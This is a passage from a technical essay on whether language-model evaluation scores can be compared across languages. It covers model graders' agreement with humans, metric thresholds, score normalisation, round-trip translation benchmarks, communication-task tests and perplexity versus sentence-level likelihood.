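Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Unlike a correlation, it falls if one grader is consistently more lenient than another. Researchers often require an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

Agreement was below that level for nearly all the language pairs, both between people and models and among people. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and type of text, and significantly worse in 20. In Japanese it did better than people for every type of text. In Maasai, an East African language with little training data, agreement was very low both among people and between people and models, so there was no reliable human standard for judging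 the models.

The clearest case of leniency was Egyptian Arabic. About 60 per cent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, rather than Egyptian. The instructions said to give zero to translations in the wrong variety, and people did so consistently, with an alpha above 0.90. The models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, and their alpha with people was negative. If people gave 0 to those 60 per cent and 90 out of 100 to the rest, while a model gave 90 to everything, the human average would be 36 and the model's would be 90. A comparison of languages based on the model's scores would miss the failure.

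Alpha within one language pair usually can't show whether a grader is more lenient in one language than in another, because people's standards may also differ between languages. Translations with known numbers of errors are a better test. *XQ-MEval* gave such translations to language models instructed to mark errors as human raters do, and found that scores for the same number of errors varied substantially between Chinese, Spanish and Japanese. All three have plenty of training data, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little training data. Similar checks would be useful for other graders, such as the one that applies IndQA's criteria.

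The best model to use as a grader also varies by language. Kreutzer and colleagues compared users' preferences with those of four models on 200 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers in each of 18 languages. Average agreement (alpha) was only 0.20 to 0.28. GPT-4o and Command A each agreed best with users in six languages, GPT-4-Turbo in five and Aya Expanse 32B in one. Using the best grader for each language would improve agreement within languages, but it would make scores even harder to compare across languages because they would come from different graders.

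The language of the prompt can also affect how well model graders agree with human ratings. In a study of six Indian languages, Kulkarni and colleagues found that agreement was higher for translations when the prompt was in the target language. For summaries, English prompts generally worked better.

### From a score difference to a human preference

Because the offset cancels when two systems are compared in one language, researchers can ask how large a score difference must be before people notice it, without settling what a single score means. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) answered this question in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, using a private Microsoft collection of human ratings that covers 6,530 pairs of systems and 94 languages.

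For each size of difference, they took the 300 pairs of systems with the closest differences on that metric. They then calculated the share in which the metric and the human ratings favoured the same system. Finally, they fitted a smooth curve to these shares:

agreement = a / (1 + exp(−b × difference))

Here a is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and b sets how quickly agreement rises. The curves give these thresholds:

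| Agreement with people | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 |
| 90% | never reached | 3.05 | 0.94 |

If one system leads another by 1.63 chrF points, there is an estimated 80 per cent chance that it will also lead in human ratings. This doesn't mean that 80 per cent of readers would prefer it, or that it is much better. The chance also depends on how similar the systems are. A system with a lead of 2 BLEU points also led in human ratings about 90 per cent of the time when the two were versions of one system, but only about 55 per cent of the time when they were unrelated. Hardly any of the systems were large language models, and the thresholds might be different for those.

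Kocmi and colleagues had too little data to fit a curve for each language, so they compared groups of language pairs. For a reference-free version of COMET, agreement rose with the score difference in much the same way for translation into English, translation out of English, and pairs that included Chinese, Japanese or Korean. For chrF, the relationship was different for the last group, so the general thresholds don't apply to it.

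Differences in slope are a likely reason, since characters in these languages tend to carry more information. Suppose an improvement that raises the score by 1.63 points in most languages raises it by only half as much, about 0.8 points, in another. The table would then give the chance of human agreement as about 66 per cent instead of 80. Separate thresholds for each language would correct this, but setting them would require many rated systems in every language.

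### Standard scores, ranks and distances from a baseline

As the CIDEr gaps in English and Hindi suggested, averaging raw scores gives more influence to languages with steep slopes, and this can decide which model comes first. In the following invented example, Model A has a quality of 80 in Language 1 and 60 in the other two, while Model B has 70 in all three. A baseline system has 50 throughout:

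| | Language 1 (offset 0, slope 1) | Language 2 (offset 20, slope 0.2) | Language 3 (offset 10, slope 0.2) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 32 | 22 | 44.7 |
| Model B | 70 | 34 | 24 | 42.7 |
| Baseline | 50 | 30 | 20 | 33.3 |

Model B is better in two of the three languages and has a higher average quality, 70 compared with 66.7. Model A still has the higher average score, because a unit of quality adds five times as much to the score in Language 1 as in the other two.

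There are three cheap ways to adjust the scores within each language before averaging:

| | Removes | Information lost | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the baseline | Offset | How good the baseline is in each language | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| Standard score | Offset and slope | The average quality in each language and how widely the models differ | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Rank (1 is best) | Offset and slope | The same, and the size of each lead | 1.67 | 1.33 |

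Subtracting the baseline's score doesn't change the slopes, so Model A stays ahead. The method also can't show that a model is weak in a language if the baseline is weak in it too.

A standard score subtracts the average of all the models in that language and divides by their standard deviation. Both the difference and the standard deviation contain the slope, so it cancels:

(score − average score) / standard deviation of scores = (quality − average quality) / standard deviation of quality

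This puts Model B ahead. But standardising gives every language the same spread of scores, including languages where the models are practically equal. Chance differences in those languages then count as much as large, real differences in others. Adding or removing a model also changes every model's standard scores.

Ranks work even if the relation between score and quality is nonlinear, as long as better output scores higher. But they count a tiny lead as much as a large one. If Model A's quality were 69 instead of 60 in Languages 2 and 3, it would have the higher average quality, 72.7 against 70, but Model B would still have the better average rank. The standard scores would correctly favour Model A.

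None of these methods can rank languages by how well one model handles them. After standardising, for example, the models average 0 in every language, even if they are all bad at Swahili. *XQ-MEval* avoids this by calculating the average and standard deviation from the scores of its translations with known numbers of errors, instead of from the scores of the models being compared. The mix of error counts is the same in every language, so a standardised score of 0 should mean roughly the same quality in each.

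The researchers tested the correction on individual translations pooled from all nine languages. Kendall's tau between the metric's ranking and the one based on error counts rose from 0.42 to 0.48 for COMET and from 0.38 to 0.41 for MetricX. These gains are small, and the test used the same collection of translations as the correction. On output from real systems translating into German and Spanish, the correction raised one metric's correlation with human ratings only from 0.45 to 0.47. It also needs a new set of checked errors for each additional language.

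### Reporting more than an average

Even a fair average across languages can hide how models compare in a particular language. Kreutzer and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers from Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 500 prompts in each of 23 languages. Aya's win rate was 49 percentage points higher than Qwen's on average, but the margin ranged from 93 points in Hebrew to −21 in English, where Qwen was ahead. A few Hebrew prompts were enough to show a significant difference between the models, but 300 Chinese prompts were not.

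They therefore recommend publishing scores for each language and task alongside any average, and taking into account which languages each model supports. Their other advice is to:

- prefer prompts written in the target language, and measure the quality of any translated ones;
- test whether differences are statistically significant and large enough to matter;
- examine the kinds of errors or prompts behind a difference;
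- publish the exact prompts, evaluation code, model outputs and scores, with version numbers.

This advice does not put two languages on the same scale, and preferring original prompts makes comparisons between languages harder because the items then differ. Publishing the outputs would help with both problems. Other researchers could score them with a different metric, or have people rate them along with a calibration set, without rerunning the original models.

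## Round-trip translation and the likelihood of parallel text

Human ratings and the metrics trained on them need some adjustment for each language. Round-trip translation is meant to avoid this by making the comparison in English. For example, a model translates an English sentence into Fijian and then back into English, and a grader who knows only English compares the result with the original. Another approach measures how well a model predicts text with the same meaning in each language, which requires no grader.

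### Out of English and back

*M-GATE* uses round-trip translation to compare 29 languages. Its 100 English items contain meaning that is often lost in translation, such as irony, idioms or who did what. The model translates each item back into English in a separate request, so it can't look up the original. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then grade how much of the meaning was preserved, from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the average to a scale from 0 to 1. Most items include a note of the meaning that must be kept, so "raining heavily" can get full marks for "raining cats and dogs".

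These are the scores for some of the languages on the 50 hardest items, averaged over all the models tested:

| | Round-trip score |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.89 |
| German | 0.88 |
| Maltese | about 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.29 |

Scores rise with the amount of text in a language on the web. Their correlation with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, is 0.86. Maltese scores far higher than its small share would predict, perhaps because the EU publishes many professional translations into it. The averages also hide recent progress. In the ten languages with the least data, the earliest models averaged about 0.33, while the best recent ones reach about 0.74.

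To check the model graders, three professional linguists graded 300 of the round trips. Their average grades correlated at 0.78 with the models' grades, and the correlation was almost the same for languages with much, moderate and little data. But the model graders were stricter than the linguists by 0.29 points out of 5 for the languages with the most data, and as strict as the linguists for those with the least. So the model graders weren't equally strict for every language, even though they graded only English texts. Correcting for this would widen the 0.60 gap between Portuguese and Fijian by only about 0.07.

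### Two translations in one score

Suppose a model keeps 90 per cent of the meaning when it translates into a language and 60 per cent when it translates back. If the losses are independent, 54 per cent survives the round trip. A language with the two figures reversed would get the same score, but someone reading a translation into it would get only 60 per cent of the meaning. *M-GATE* describes its scores as "what a user would actually experience", but most users need translation in only one direction.

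Translating there and back also widens the score gaps between languages. If a model keeps 90 per cent of the meaning in each direction for one language and 60 per cent for another, it scores 81 and 36, so a gap of 30 points becomes 45. Using one strong model for all the return translations would make models easier to compare within a language, but it wouldn't make scores comparable across languages, because that model would also read some languages better than others.

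Errors in the two directions can also cancel out. If a model translates "raining cats and dogs" into Spanish word for word, a Spanish reader will be puzzled, but a literal translation back restores the English idiom. *M-GATE* includes idioms to catch literal translation, but it could miss cases like this one. It acknowledges that meaning can survive by luck or through compensating errors, and that the score can't show which direction caused a problem. It also cites earlier research in which round-trip quality rose with human ratings of one-way quality.

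In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) tested a longer round trip, translating 200 English texts through chains of four languages and then back into English. Losses compound over the five translations. A model that keeps 95 per cent of a text each time ends with 77 per cent, and one that keeps 80 per cent ends with 33 per cent. A model grader deducted points for errors, and a text passed if it scored at least 80 out of 100. For Gemini 3 Flash, 97 per cent of the texts passed in chains of languages with plenty of data, compared with 59 per cent in chains through African and South American languages. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 89 and 32 per cent.

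Long translation chains distinguish between models well, but they can't show in which language the meaning was lost. One chain runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, and a low score could come from any of them.

To check that round trips measure something users care about, Skorobogat and colleagues ran a simpler version through one language at a time, using seven languages, and compared the results with votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The correlation was 0.94, which with six model configurations means that the two rankings differed only by one swap between neighbours. The sample is small, since the six configurations were three models, each with and without a reasoning mode. The comparison also tests only the ranking of models, not whether scores from different chains are on the same scale.

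### Copying the source

A model can pass a round-trip translation test without translating. If it is asked to translate English into Fijian but returns the original English, there is nothing to translate back, so the final text matches the original.

Bapna and colleagues guarded against this when they built Google's thousand-language system. Their round-trip score combines chrF, calculated between the original and the returned English, with an automatic check of which language the intermediate text is in. The score requires no reference translations, so it can be used for languages that have none. Because chrF always compares English with English here, differences in spelling and script don't affect it directly, though it still gives higher scores to translations that return the original wording.

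Modern neural systems seem to copy too, although Skorobogat and colleagues describe copying as a flaw only of early statistical ones. Google's system was neural, and it often wrote another variety of English when asked for Nigerian Pidgin. Their own data also contain an odd result. Nemotron 3 Nano, the weakest model they tested, passed none of the 200 texts in the chain through Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish and Persian, but it passed 1.5 and 4.5 per cent in the two chains with the least-resourced languages. One possible explanation is that it left some texts in English or Spanish when it should have written Quechua or Guarani.

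The graders in *M-GATE* see only the two English texts, so they wouldn't notice if a model had copied the English instead of translating it. However, a model that copied every sentence would score close to 1. The average for Fijian is 0.29, so copying on that scale can't have been common there. Reading the intermediate translations would show whether a particular model copied. Automatic checks of their language are less reliable when a model writes a close relative of the requested language, such as Hindi instead of Maithili.

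### Distinctions that English does not make

Hindi has different words for a mother's brother (*mama*) and a father's brother (*chacha*), while English calls both "uncle". If a model picks the wrong Hindi word, it is still translated back into English as "uncle", and the sentence gets full marks. A round-trip test that starts in English can't detect such errors, even when they are serious for a Hindi reader.

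Meaning can also disappear when the model makes no mistake. Turkish uses the pronoun *o* for both "he" and "she", so a correct translation into Turkish may not show whether a person is a man or a woman, and the model has to guess when translating back. *M-GATE* concedes that a lower score can come from a weaker model or from a greater distance between English and the other language, and that it can't measure how much each contributes. It also says little about translation between two languages other than English.

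Starting from Hindi would show whether a model preserves the difference between the two uncles. But the graders would have to compare two Hindi texts, and their grades might not match those for other languages. Comparing only English texts makes the grades more consistent across languages, but it tests only what English can express.

People also want models to do more than translate. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one-way translation scores predict scores on nine other benchmarks. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the median correlation with the translation metric xCOMET was 0.91. For INCLUDE, a benchmark of questions rooted in regional knowledge, the median correlation across all the translation metrics was only 0.62. Translation may therefore be a useful first check of a model's ability in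 a language, but it's a weaker guide to what the model knows about the places where people speak it.

### Success at a shared task

Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MUG-Eval*, replaced the grader with a task that either succeeds or fails. Two copies of the same model have to communicate in the language being tested:

- In a guessing game, one copy knows a secret word and the other has 100 candidates. The second may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions.
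- In a reading task, one copy has a passage from BELEBELE and the other has the question and four possible answers. The second may ask up to 10 yes-or-no questions.
- In a programming task, one copy describes a short Python function and the other rebuilds it from the description. The new code has to pass the original's tests.

A program checks that the questions and descriptions are in the right language, so a model can't succeed by using English. The replies to the yes-or-no questions are always in English. Song and colleagues tested eight models in 30 languages, ten each with high, medium and low resources. GPT-4o's success rates were:

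| | English | High (including English) | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 75.7% | 72.6% | 69.2% | 44.8% |
| Reading task | 85.6% | 77.3% | 74.3% | 58.8% |
| Programming task | 88.4% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 74.7% |

Success means the same thing in every language, so these rates are easier to interpret than BLEU scores. But the size of the gap depends on the task. GPT-4o's success rate in low-resource languages is 31 points below its English rate in the guessing game, but only 14 points below in the programming task. One reason may be that the second copy also receives the first line of the function, which includes the function's English name. A model that reads "triangle_area" can often write the code even if the Swahili description is poor.

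The items are not perfectly parallel either. Google Translate produced the words for the guessing game, and a bad translation could make a word harder to guess in one language. In the reading task, the passages are in the language being tested, so the score depends on reading as well as writing. When Song and colleagues examined failed conversations in English and Korean, most errors in this task came from the copy that had to understand the passage. When they replaced the passages with versions in five high-resource languages, the new scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with the original ones across languages.

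Some results are hard to explain by language ability. In the programming task, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 84 per cent of the time in the medium-resource languages but 75 per cent in the high-resource ones. The model probably doesn't write Lithuanian and Hebrew better than French and German. A description also fails if it copies more than 20 consecutive characters of code, so violations of rules like this may account for some of the difference.

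Across models and languages, success rates in the three tasks correlated at 0.76 or more with scores on established benchmarks. Large differences between strong and weak models could produce much of that correlation, so it doesn't prove that the tasks are equally hard in every language. Song and colleagues also point out that a minimal text scores as well as an elegant one if both accomplish the task.

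### How surprised a model is by a text

Language models work by predicting the next token, so the probabilities they give to an existing text can serve as a test. Adding up the cost of every token in bits, as for cross-mutual information, gives the model's total surprise at a sentence:

total = −Σ log₂ P(token | earlier tokens)

A lower total means better prediction. Researchers often divide it by the length of the text before reporting it:

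- *Perplexity* is 2 raised to the power of total / number of tokens. A perplexity of 32 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 32 equally likely tokens.
- *Bits per byte* is total / number of bytes, where a byte is a unit of computer storage. In the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Chinese character three.
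- *Sentence-level negative log-likelihood* is the total itself, without any division. Researchers usually calculate it with natural logarithms, which multiplies every value by the same constant and so leaves rankings unchanged.

Dividing by length makes sense when comparing texts of different lengths in one language. Between languages it can create a difference where none exists. Suppose a model needs 60 bits for a sentence in one language and 60 bits for its translation:

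| | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Tokens | 12 | 20 |
| Perplexity | 32 | 8 |
| Bytes | 60 | 120 |
| Bits per byte | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The model predicts both sentences equally well, but Language 2 looks much better on perplexity and bits per byte because its text is longer.

### Fifty small models and BLOOM

*Apples to Apples?* tests how much this matters in practice. It uses 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. Each model learned from a single language, with about 20 million words of text that had the same content in all ten. Unequal training data therefore can't explain the differences between languages. The researchers scored the models on the parallel sentences of Flores-200 and correlated each measure with the length of the text:

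| | Length counted in | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Sentence total | tokens | −0.19 |
| Sentence total | bytes | 0.14 |
| Sentence total | characters | −0.38 |

The first three correlations are strong and significant, with longer texts getting better scores. None of the correlations for the sentence total is significant, but with only ten languages, the 95 per cent interval around −0.38 runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.3, so the total could still depend somewhat on length.

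Much of the pattern in perplexity comes from vocabulary size. A model with a small vocabulary splits text into more tokens, so the same total surprisal is divided among more tokens, which lowers perplexity. Models with small vocabularies ranked highest regardless of language.

The same problem appears in multilingual models. BLOOM, an open model, had very little Russian in its training data, yet its perplexity was better on Russian than on the other three languages tested, English, Chinese and Arabic. A tokeniser trained on little Russian breaks it into small pieces, sometimes single bytes. If a Russian letter takes 5 bits as one token, the perplexity is 32. If the same 5 bits are spread over two tokens, the perplexity falls to 5.7. The first byte of a Russian letter is also easy to predict, because it has only two possible values.

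Bits per byte ranked Chinese worst, although Chinese had the second-largest share of BLOOM's training data. Chinese expresses the same content in fewer bytes, so dividing the total by bytes raises its score. Only the sentence total ranked the four languages in the order of their training data. This supports using the sentence total if more data means better prediction, which is plausible but may not hold in every language.

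### Does the wording matter?

A sentence can have many correct translations, and a model's perplexity will be higher on some than on others. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) repeats an invented example from *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025). In the example, a Spanish sentence about playing chess has a perplexity of 20. The English translation "Do you know how to play chess" has a perplexity of 22, and "Can you play chess" has 18. Which language looks easier therefore depends on which English translation the test uses.

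Poelman and de Lhoneux compared 1,997 English news sentences with four German versions of each. Two versions were independent translations, and the other two reworded those translations as much as possible. They trained one small model on English and one on German, then calculated the average surprise per token for each sentence. For 47 per cent of the English sentences, the score fell between the lowest and highest German scores, so the choice of German version could determine which language scored better.

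Averages over all the sentences were steadier. The four German sets averaged 6.43 to 6.64, against 6.91 for English, so German looked easier in every set. Poelman and de Lhoneux then ranked the four German versions of each sentence by score and made four new sets, from the easiest versions to the hardest. The new averages ran from 5.89 to 7.23, so whether a researcher found German easier or harder to predict than English would depend on which set they used.

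This shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is likely. Nobody would assemble a test by choosing the version of each sentence that is hardest for a model. If someone picked versions at random, the averages over nearly 2,000 sentences would almost certainly stay close to those of the original sets, and German would still look easier.

*Apples to Apples?* responds similarly, arguing that free rewording can change how much information a sentence carries. It therefore repeats the test with only the two independent translations. It also uses sentence totals, which Poelman and de Lhoneux had not tested for consistency. English had a lower total than either translation, and even than a set made from the easier version of each sentence. The ranking was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer but settled at around 500.

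The reply is convincing about random differences in wording, though only for English and German, and less convincing about systematic differences. If a translator always writes fuller sentences, the total rises for every sentence, and a larger test doesn't help. Poelman and de Lhoneux found a likely case in French. They divided each language's total by the length of the same English text, so the languages were ranked by total alone. French stood out from the other five languages because its translations were long, although its average surprise per token was lower than English's.

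Consistent rankings don't prove that a measure is fair either. In *Apples to Apples?*, bits per byte and the sentence total each gave the same ranking for every set of German translations, but the two rankings differed. In other tests, rankings by sentence total varied more between collections of text than rankings by the other measures. The paper presents this variation as a strength, since a measure that mostly reflects the script will give the same ranking on any text. The variation also means that a ranking from one collection may not hold for another.

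### What a low total leaves open

The sentence total assumes that languages need about the same amount of information to express the same content. That may not be true. Turkish verb endings can show whether the speaker saw an event or only heard about it, which English verbs leave out. If both endings are equally likely, choosing between them costs even a perfect model one bit. The total therefore has two parts:

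total = bits that a perfect model would need + extra bits of the actual model

A high total in Turkish could come from either part, just as a low test score can come from hard items or a weak model. *Apples to Apples?* acknowledges this and argues that it is a property of the languages, unlike the effects of tokenisation or script. That makes the sentence total a better measure than perplexity for this purpose, but the total still doesn't show how well a model has learned Turkish.

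Comparing two models on the same Turkish text avoids the problem, because the bits a perfect model would need are the same for both and cancel out. The difference is also measured in bits in every language, so if a new model saves 6 bits per sentence in Turkish and 3 in English, it has improved more in Turkish by this measure. Gains of 6 and 3 BLEU points would not support that conclusion. The texts still have to be equally detailed, and they must not be in either model's training data. Flores-200 is public, so its sentences may already be in a model's training data in some of the languages.

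Like cross-mutual information, the sentence total needs probabilities that many closed models don't provide. Even with them, a model that predicts text well may not give good answers. Poelman and de Lhoneux note that lower perplexity sometimes goes with less natural text. Training a model to follow instructions can make its answers more useful while making it worse at predicting news articles. A clinic that wants to answer patients' questions in Swahili would learn more from having Swahili-speaking doctors check a sample of the answers than from the sentence total.
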